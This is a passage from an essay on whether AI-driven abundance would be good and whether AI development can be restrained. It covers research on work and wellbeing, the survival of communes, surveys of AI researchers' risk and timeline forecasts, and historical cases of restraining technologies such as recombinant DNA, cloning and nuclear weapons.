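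The Marienthal study is the best-known evidence that people deteriorate without work, but the villagers had also become very poor. The researchers sorted families by their state of mind. Those they called "unbroken" had 34 schillings a month for each adult, the resigned had 30, the despairing 25 and the apathetic 19. That pattern is consistent with poverty causing much of the harm, but the study can't separate the effects of losing money from those of losing purpose.

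A recent experiment separates the effects of work from those of money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, divided 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh into three groups. One group was paid to collect survey information for two months, another received the same amount of money without working, and a comparison group received neither work nor money. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash alone did. When later offered another week of work without pay, 66% of the workers were willing to do it.

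This result is particularly relevant because Bangladesh largely bars the refugees from employment, so people in the camps had little reason to feel ashamed of having no job, and work still helped them. But the refugees were also confined, poor and cut off from nearly everything else that people do with free time. A job may be worth much more to them than to someone who is free to travel, play in a band or see friends. Two months is also too short to tell whether they would have tired of the work.

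Evidence from Germany points the other way. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed unemployed people who reached retirement. Their life satisfaction rose, even though their income and daily routine hardly changed, while people who retired from a job felt about the same as before. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If so, part of the misery of unemployment comes from breaking a social rule that people should work, and that part would disappear in a society without the rule.

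The two results can both be right. Losing a job takes away a respectable identity, company, a timetable and the feeling of being useful. A society without work could restore the identity just by changing its expectations, but it would have to supply the rest in other ways. Bostrom's replies about purpose are in effect proposals for doing that.

People may need only a little paid work to get its psychological benefits. In *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone*, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) analyzed surveys of about 71,000 British adults from 2009 to 2018. People who moved from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less had better mental health, and longer hours brought little further improvement. The study can't rule out that people took jobs because they were already feeling better. If the result holds, a society with only a fifth of today's work left for humans could share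 it out and keep most of the psychological gain. That wouldn't be possible at the top of Bostrom's ladder, where no useful work is left to share.

Evidence about people whose work AI has actually taken over is thin. The nearest studies concern workers who kept their jobs:

- Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers*, used German data from 2000 to 2020. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI showed no clear decline in mental health or life satisfaction, and their physical health seemed slightly better. When the economists used workers' own reports of their exposure instead, they found a small drop in satisfaction.
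- Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with more than 3,500 people for *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation*. People who wrote something with a chatbot's help generally produced better text, but when they moved on to a task without it, they reported less interest and more boredom.

The German data end before chatbots became common, and the experiments measured changes in mood over minutes, so neither shows how a translator feels five years after losing their last client.

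### How long utopian communities survived

Dozens of groups in nineteenth-century America tried to create utopias. Robert Owen, a rich Welsh mill owner, bought a town in Indiana in 1825, named it New Harmony and invited anyone to join a community based on equality and education. Hundreds came, but they argued about the constitution and about who was doing the work, and the experiment collapsed after about two years. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy and shared all property, kept some villages going for more than a century.

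This contrast is typical. In *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000), the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes from the period. After 20 years, 39% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6% of the secular ones. If the risk of collapse was constant, it was about 5% a year for a religious commune and 13% for a secular one.

Sosis and Eric Bressler looked for the reason in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They counted the sacrifices that each of 83 communes demanded, such as giving up alcohol, private property or contact with outsiders. Their theory was that hard rules keep out people who want the benefits without contributing, and so help the remaining members trust each other. Religious communes with more rules did last longer, but the number of rules made no difference among secular communes, which the theory hadn't predicted. People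 may be more willing to accept a rule without argument if they think it comes from God than if they think other people made it.

The comparison can't prove that religion kept the communes together. Religious groups often arrived with a shared language, a trusted leader and years of life together, whereas Owen took almost anyone. How long a commune lasted is also a poor measure of how good life was in it. Strict communes survived partly by making it hard to leave, and a commune that broke up after five happy years counts as a failure in these data.

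Abundance would have removed some common causes of collapse in the other communes, including debt, bad harvests and resentment of people who didn't do their share of the work. If machines had done the farming at New Harmony, people would have minded idle neighbours less, but they would still have quarrelled over the constitution. Members of a failed commune could also go home to ordinary America, whereas people would have nowhere else to go if an attempt to turn the whole world into one commune failed.

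The Israeli kibbutzim, mostly secular communities that shared their income equally, offer some evidence about wealth. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, since they could earn more elsewhere. After a financial crisis in the 1980s, many kibbutzim gave up equal sharing, but the richer ones kept more of it because their members had more to lose by leaving. If machines did all the work, members could no longer earn more elsewhere, which would remove the most common reason for the ablest to leave, but members who disliked living with the others would still want to go.

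## What experts and the public expect

Lottery winners and kibbutz members can show how people respond to money or equality, but not what will happen if machines outdo people at everything. One way to judge how likely a good outcome is would be to ask the people who build such machines and everyone who will have to live with them. Their answers show whether people who know the technology well regard a good outcome as certain, but they are opinions and can't prove that a utopia is possible or inevitable.

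### How researchers divided their bets in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They were asked to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible long-run effects on humanity.

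Respondents had to assume that advanced AI would exist, so their answers are only about whether continued progress would lead to a good or bad world.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median answer, industry | Median answer, academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
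| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 5% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each median comes from a different person. If three people were each certain of a different outcome, the median for every outcome would be zero. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, higher than the median because some researchers gave very high probabilities. One in ten gave that outcome at least 25%.

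About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

### What an answer of 10% or 20% rules out

Anyone who thinks that utopia is inevitable once machines surpass people has to give good outcomes a 100% chance and extinction none. A researcher who gives an extremely good outcome a 10% or 20% chance thinks it is possible but unlikely, which contradicts the claim that it is inevitable.

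Grace and colleagues also found that 64% of the researchers surveyed gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. These researchers think an extremely good outcome is possible but not guaranteed, so at most 36% could believe that utopia is inevitable. Not all of that 36% do, because the group includes anyone who gave "extremely good" no probability.

Even a much higher number wouldn't have shown that researchers think utopia is inevitable. A researcher might give an extremely good outcome a 95% chance because she expects governments to regulate AI strictly. She would think utopia is likely, but her forecast would depend on that regulation. Similarly, a commenter on *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a blog post by the political commentator Richard Hanania, suspects that some optimistic forecasts already assume governments will ban or curb the technology,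 which would mean those forecasts give no reason to leave it alone.

### The survey that came out in 2026

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio covers them in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On average, researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3%. That is close to the 20% risk for this century in MacAskill's rough figures.

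The median answer to the same question doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the later survey, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, depending on the wording, and in the later survey 51% did across all wordings combined. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

Researchers disagree far more than a median suggests. Hanania reports that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. His conclusion is slightly overstated, because a large majority agrees that the risk isn't zero. But with answers this far apart, very few respondents hold a view close to the average.

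The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and some said that people know too little to estimate it. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk before 2050 at 60–80%, while others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, according to Omni's summary of the poll, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Experts who think the risk can't be estimated would have had to invent percentages or skip the question in Grace's survey.

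### What the public expects

The public is much less hopeful about AI than experts are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, reported by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found both groups less hopeful, with only 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public taking a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. Neither group had a majority who expected AI to be a net benefit in any particular area of life, whereas most of Pew's experts expected it to help medical care and the economy.

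These percentages are shares of people, so they can't be compared with the probabilities in Grace's survey. If every adult in a country thought AI had a 60% chance of doing good, all of them might tell a pollster they expected a good effect, and the result would be 100%. The 83% of Americans who didn't expect a positive effect also didn't all expect a negative one, since some may have been unsure or expected good and bad to cancel out.

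Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology better, but people who already like AI are also more likely to choose it as a career, and many experts earn their living from it. The public also seems to expect less of AI. Portfolio cites a panel study in which the public predicted less progress than experts did on 71% of questions. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median guess was 10%. So some people may doubt that AI will transform their lives because they doubt it will be very capable, not because they expect it to be used badly.

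However, the team that ran another survey of AI researchers told Tech Brew (2025) that the researchers closest to the technology were more uncertain about it. The team said that "distance lends enchantment", and counted company leaders and evangelists for AI among the people who were too sure of themselves.

### Whether AI should go slower, and whether it could

Researchers were split on whether AI should develop more slowly. Grace and colleagues asked them which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

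| Preferred pace | 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than now | 35% | 34% |
| The current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Faster than now | 38% | 34% |

The share who wanted progress to be "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, and opinion may have moved further since. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary pause. That is over half in total, compared with about a third in the earlier surveys. But the Cybernews question was about the most powerful models, not AI in general, and the poll followed a summer of alarming news about AI agents. In a random sample of this size, chance alone could also shift a figure like 40% by nine or ten points either way.

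Many of the same researchers were still hopeful. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. Someone can want AI to slow down and still expect it to turn out well, particularly if they think people will take the time to get it right.

None of these findings shows whether anyone could slow AI down. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the main obstacle to slowing down, the fear that competitors will carry on.

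Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: funding, research effort, work on training data, work on algorithms, or the fall in the cost of computing. They thought that all five had contributed substantially and that cheaper computing had mattered most. If they are right, AI progress depends on things that governments and investors could cut back, so those people's choices affect whether it continues. Whether they would ever agree to cut back is a political question. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood what they were asked, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented all progress.

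Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive don't show that it is unstoppable either. In a 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but respondents had to assume that scientific work would continue "without major negative disruption". An enforced worldwide ban would presumably count as a disruption, so the date is a guess about when machines would reach that level if nobody stopped AI.

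### How much depends on the wording

When researchers in the same survey were asked about occupations instead of tasks, their date for a 50% chance was 2116, almost 70 years later, even though an occupation consists largely of tasks. In late 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why it is so large, but suggest that people may think differently after considering particular jobs, such as surgeon or lorry driver.

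The questions about catastrophe show a smaller inconsistency. Each respondent saw only one version.

| What respondents gave a probability for, 2023 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or a similar loss of power | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |

Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so it can't be more probable than the disaster itself. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave higher answers, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine. These differences are small compared with those in another study that Grace and colleagues cite, where college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the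 odds of some unlikely events for comparison. Experts used to working with probabilities might be more consistent, but the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer. But it had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched events. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower, but expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report.

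"Extremely good" has no fixed meaning. Two researchers might expect the same future, in which a few people own the machines and everyone else lives on an allowance, yet put it in different categories. "The long run" could mean fifty years or a million. A world that most people would call extremely good might get a very low score from MacAskill, who would compare it with the best feasible world.

More specific questions avoid some of this. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that in spring 2026 the institute asked its panel how AI would affect people's creativity, relationships, problem-solving and ability to make hard choices. It also asked about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg column on Insider.gr. People could agree on whether that had happened. But specific questions can miss what matters most. For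 example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This is a forecast of how large AI's effects will be, and large effects don't necessarily make life better.

### Who answers, and how well they predict

Grace and colleagues got responses from 15% of the researchers they contacted in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Such rates are normal for large surveys of experts, but the people who reply may differ from those who don't. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If only 20% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the figure for everyone invited would be about 23% (0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 20%).

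Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague and offering $50, and they found no sign that the people who replied were very different from those who didn't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the method is much stronger than usual for surveys of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question about extinction to people at Harvard who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure in 2023, which shows how much worse the problem could be.

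The 2024 survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. The respondents also answered well over a year before the results appeared, so they had not seen the models of 2025 or 2026.

The researchers' record at predicting AI isn't encouraging. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task within 45 years. By the end of 2024 they had cut that to 18 years. If the 2016 forecast had been right, the remaining time would have fallen by only 8 years, so either the earlier forecast was much too late or the recent one is much too early.

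Machine-learning researchers know most about when advanced AI might arrive. Whether a world with it would be good depends on how governments share the gains, whether countries avoid war and what people find worth doing, and the researchers have no special knowledge of these subjects. Nobody will be able to check their answers for decades, and even then people may disagree about whether the future turned out well.

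## The historical record of technologies that spread and technologies held back

Researchers who forecast when machines will be able to do every task have to assume that nobody stops the work first. People have tried to hold back many other technologies, and the history of those attempts offers some evidence about whether anyone could stop this one. It can show how long people succeeded and what they gave up to do so, but not that a technology would have spread whatever they did, since nobody can rerun the past with different choices.

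The boldest recent argument that people can't hold back AI comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water reaches the valley floor sooner or later. (Amodei's bus, which people can steer but not stop, allows them rather more control.) The essay makes four claims:

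1. Physics and earlier inventions largely fix the order in which people discover technologies.
2. People can delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but they can't do without it.
3. AI that replaces workers entirely is such a technology, so full automation is inevitable.
4. Full automation is desirable, so people should hurry it along.

Many people hope that AI will assist workers instead of replacing them, but Barnett and colleagues doubt it. They point out that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any human cleaners. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to almost every job, and that any country that refused to use AI would soon fall far behind.

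### Inventions that several people made at once

Independent inventors often reach the same result at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France worked out the process that still produces the world's aluminium, without knowing about each other. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. Barnett and colleagues conclude that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

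In a 1922 article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They asked whether the steamboat wasn't bound to come once people had boats and steam engines.

The list is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Bell had died in 1875, people would have had telephones anyway. But nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray. Their case shows what happens without one inventor, whereas a ban that most governments enforced would stop nearly all of them.

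Simultaneous invention is also compatible with a lot of missed opportunities. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to 1,000 apples on a tree, with 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The share of apples that exactly *k* people reach for is roughly:

1 / (e × *k*!)

About 37% of the apples attract nobody, 37% attract one person and 26% attract two or more. So 42% of the apples that anyone takes would look like simultaneous discoveries, although more than a third of the crop is still on the tree. If people keep reaching, though, only about 14% of the apples would remain after two such rounds and 0.7% after five. (Real inventions differ in difficulty, so the hardest might hang there much longer.)

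Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development efforts don't effectively cease. Those efforts could cease because of extinction, a collapse of civilisation or a lasting decision to stop. The conjecture doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order. Bostrom has long recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which would be pointless if the order were fixed.

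### Wheels without carts

Barnett and colleagues also cite similarities between societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, similar to those in Spain. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies find it regardless of their other beliefs.

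Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, replies with a well-known exception from the same region. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't build carts. The Maya built a nearly straight road more than sixty miles long and carried their loads along it on foot. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but still loaded goods on the animals' backs.

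Steep trails may explain some of this, since wheelbarrows are hard to use on steps. Still, the example refutes the claim that societies at a similar level always find the same solutions in the same order. It is less of a problem for a claim about the long run, because the Spanish brought carts. Drago expects that reply and calls it unfalsifiable. If a thousand years without a technology only means that we haven't waited long enough, no evidence could count against the theory. He adds that learning about carts from an invader isn't the same as inventing them.

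### How competition takes choices away

Scholars who study a technology up close tend to find people making choices, while those who study whole centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2015 that both can be right at their own scale, and he restated the idea in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. For example, a historian of early bicycle makers sees rival designs and no certainty about which will win. Over several centuries, however, transport gets faster almost everywhere, and the choices of individual designers can't explain that trend.

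Dafoe's explanation is military and economic competition, and it works in steps:

- A new technology makes some new way of living or fighting possible, and many groups ignore it.
- One group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger.
- The other groups then copy it, or lose land, customers or soldiers to the group that did.
- After enough time, the technology is everywhere, including in places where most people disliked it.

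A government that fears defeat may adopt the technology before anyone has lost a war. Milner and Solstad offer some statistical support for this in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that leaders do more to speed up adoption when competition between states is stronger, because they want to avoid attack or coercion by other countries.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Its rulers brought gunmaking under central control in the seventeenth century and, in his telling, paid the gunsmiths not to make guns until people forgot how. For about 200 years samurai stayed at the top of a feudal society. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannon. Within 15 years the old regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

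Japanese farmers kept thousands of guns to scare off boars and other animals, so the country didn't really forget about them. But Japan fell far behind in weapons, and its choice lasted only until a stronger power ended it. Because it was surrounded by sea, Japan had more time than a country on the Asian steppe would have had. Someone who rejects Dafoe's conclusion could also point out that 200 years is a very long delay.

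As in the race that Vinge described, the pressure would end if every country chose to stop, and Dafoe says that military competition has declined in modern times. Kulveit makes a similar point against Mechanize. He thinks Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who are trying to make human labour worthless. A commenter replied that the first group has almost no chance of winning. Neither offers much evidence, but if the future depends on coordination, people can work on improving it.

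Dafoe is more doubtful about changing the order in which technologies arrive. His example is the seat belt, which someone could have invented before the car. To do this deliberately, you would have to spot two technologies that are both nearly feasible and predict where each would lead decades later. Investors would pay a great deal to know even one feasible next step, so he doubts that reformers can easily see two. He still considers the idea very important, because the whole field of AI safety depends on it.

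### Technologies that spread without making life better

Competition selects for whatever gives a group an advantage, even if it makes people no happier. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread over most of the world because it supported larger populations and stronger states. Yet the health and welfare of the typical person probably declined from the start of farming until the industrial revolution. A technology can therefore be close to unstoppable and still make most people's lives worse for thousands of years.

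Barnett and colleagues expect automation to go much better than that. They predict cures that add decades to people's lives, an end to chronic pain, and a greater capacity for joy. Keller, a blogger who shares much of their determinism, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that they argue for inevitability at length but give the good outcome "a paragraph and a half". Keller agrees that how people produce things shapes their society. Rice growers, for example, need shared irrigation, while wheat farmers can manage as separate families. Keller therefore worries about a world in which governments no longer need their citizens' labour.

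Matthew Barnett's own forecast for wages sounds far from utopian. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett gave a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they would within 100. He doesn't think people would starve. In his exchange with Kulveit, he says they could live on welfare, dividends, gifts from relatives or jobs where customers prefer a human being, such as childcare, and that a vastly richer economy could easily afford to support everyone. Drago objects, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that people would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

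### Five attempts at restraint

Katja Grace argued in a 2022 essay, *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, that people who call technology unstoppable forget the many times they have seen it stopped. Her examples include gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population), geoengineering and much medical research. AI Impacts has since looked for technologies that people did not pursue despite strong incentives. One example is vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have produced results sooner in 2020, but the first such study of Covid-19 began only in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

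A long list of examples can't tell us how restraint works, so it helps to look at a few cases in more detail.

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. Scientists observed the pause until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Researchers would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory and do the riskier experiments in sealed rooms. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as the feared accidents did not happen.

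The pause lasted about seven months, but the rules delayed some scientists for longer. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. The company Genentech produced human insulin first, using a gene made from chemicals, which the guidelines didn't cover, and diabetics could buy human insulin from 1982. Restraint delayed the technology slightly and redirected it towards safer methods. So many scientists probably went along with the restraint because it was never meant to stop the technology.

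Human reproductive cloning has met much stronger resistance. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. The United Nations called for a ban in 2005, in a nonbinding declaration that many countries voted against. The United States has no federal law that bans reproductive cloning outright. As far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned human being, though a company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had.

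Human cloning has been held back for nearly thirty years, but the ban is only one reason. Dolly was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method. They had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and obtained two healthy babies. Few parents or doctors would accept those odds with a child. Going without human cloning has done little harm so far, mainly to people who can't have a genetically related child in any other way.

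Voters and regulators have held back nuclear power, a technology that already worked. In 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point not to switch on a finished plant. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, and Germany did so in 2023. In the United States, regulators approved no new reactor for construction from the end of the 1970s until 2012. Fear of accidents was part of the reason, particularly after Three Mile Island in 1979, but high interest rates and weak demand for electricity had already led companies to cancel many orders.

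France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity, and China is still building them. Restraint delayed nuclear power in other countries and led them to use other fuels, often with deadly results. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close reactors was costing about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power.

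For Barnett and colleagues, nuclear weapons are a much better test than nuclear power, since no conventional weapon is nearly as powerful. The United States built the first in 1945, the Soviet Union followed in 1949, and nine countries have them now. Nobody stopped the invention, but the weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

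The restraint came from a 1968 treaty, inspections, limits on the sale of materials, and American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany. It has had serious downsides. Countries have imposed sanctions on each other and bombed each other's reactors, and the allies' safety still depends on another country's willingness to fight a nuclear war. But the weapons have spread much more slowly than many people expected. As a commenter on Kulveit's post broadly notes, the total number has also fallen, from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, though that could be partly luck.

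Biological weapons are the most worrying case. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and a treaty that took effect in 1975 banned their development and stockpiling but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its own programme, partly under cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The truth came out only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

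The treaty therefore failed for almost twenty years in the country where it mattered most. The United States and Britain did give up these weapons, and most other countries never built them, so the treaty wasn't useless. But the countries that complied risked facing a weapon they had given up.

### Whether restraint needs a substitute

Barnett and colleagues say it is easy to restrain a technology when something else does nearly the same job at nearly the same price. Germany could close its nuclear reactors because it could burn coal instead. If restraint succeeds only in such cases, AI will be very hard to restrain, since nothing else could do every kind of work.

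| Technology | Result of restraint | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Delayed for months and redirected to safer methods | Not for most of the research |
| Human reproductive cloning | Stopped so far | Yes for most would-be parents, but not for copying a particular person |
| Nuclear power | Delayed in some countries and redirected to other fuels | Yes, mainly coal and gas |
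| Nuclear weapons | Spread delayed; invention not stopped | No, unless an ally's weapons count |
| Biological weapons | Stopped in the United States; hidden in the Soviet Union until about 1992 | Yes for nuclear powers |

Nuclear power fits well with the claim that countries can hold back a technology when they have a substitute. So does Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. His advisers thought these weapons added little for a country that had nuclear weapons, while poorer enemies might gain a lot if the technology spread. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and built biological weapons anyway, so a substitute isn't enough to make restraint work.

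A substitute doesn't seem necessary either. Biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 had no other way to join genes. Sweden gave up its bomb program without a formal ally to protect it, though it cooperated secretly with NATO and may have expected help. South Africa had no ally to protect it when it dismantled its weapons, but its government expected to hand over power and faced fewer enemies than before. In these cases people gave up something they couldn't replace because their desire for it had weakened or other goals mattered more to them.

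Barnett and colleagues could answer that the pause at Asilomar was too short to count and that a Swedish bomb would never have been decisive. They argue that even a perfected cloning technique would take decades or centuries to give a country much of an advantage, so a single generation without cloning proves little. A commenter on Kulveit's post disagrees, and thinks that millions of copies of a mathematician such as John von Neumann would be an immense advantage. If a government had cloned him in 2000, the copies would now be in their mid-twenties, and it might already have begun to benefit.

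Drago objects that Mechanize's essay starts by claiming that inventions follow almost automatically when their prerequisites exist, but later limits the claim to technologies with a decisive advantage. If people then count every abandoned technology as lacking that advantage, no example can disprove the theory. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues handle some of their examples. They could make the claim testable by saying in advance how large the advantage must be and how soon it must arrive. AI would probably still meet those conditions, because a company that automates its work can benefit within months.

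Drago also argues that people can create a substitute where none exists. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments worried about the climate subsidised them, manufacturers learned from making more of them, and prices fell until they could often compete. (Renewables produced about a third of all electricity in 2024, not close to half, as Drago says.) Dafoe, by contrast, thinks that technologies usually win because of their costs and benefits, so investing much earlier in solar or wind power might not have changed the path of development very much.

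For AI, Drago proposes tools that help people do their jobs, systems that are superhuman in one field such as biology, and personal models that work only for their owner. Barnett and colleagues would say that a fully independent system will eventually beat any tool that needs a human operator. That may well be true for cleaning rooms. But if people mostly want AI to provide a cure for cancer, a system that studies only proteins might give them much of what they want, and they would then lose less from a ban on more general systems. Drago admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work, and he has a stake in it because his company builds the personal models.

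Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks people who really believed automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone. This is a mistake much like the idle argument. A company can be sure that someone will build a product and still want to build it first and take the profit. Drago also says that so few people can improve the best AI systems that Meta reportedly raised its offer to one researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If workers are that scarce, the invitation still matters, because the field would slow if many of them refused, at least until others learned to do the work or machines did it.

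Restraint also depends on being able to detect cheating. A country that makes its own nuclear bomb material needs reactors or enrichment plants, which satellites and inspectors have a good chance of finding, but a germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory. AI resembles both, because training the largest models takes huge data centres and specialised chips, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy. The United States tried in the 1990s to control strong encryption, which is also software, and the attempt collapsed within about five years. China, however, kept its method of making silk from spreading west for centuries, another commenter on Kulveit's post notes, even though anyone who learned it could have made a fortune. But China was guarding a profitable monopoly, while AI companies have sometimes published their methods or given their models away.

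Most of the restraint in the table delayed a technology rather than stopping it, which Barnett and colleagues treat as close to failure. Keller thinks the way a society reaches an unavoidable result can matter a great deal. Britain was going to lose its empire eventually, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Delaying AI might similarly give people time to learn how to control it. Keller accepts that some people would also die of diseases that an earlier AI could have cured.

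### Technologies that left no trace

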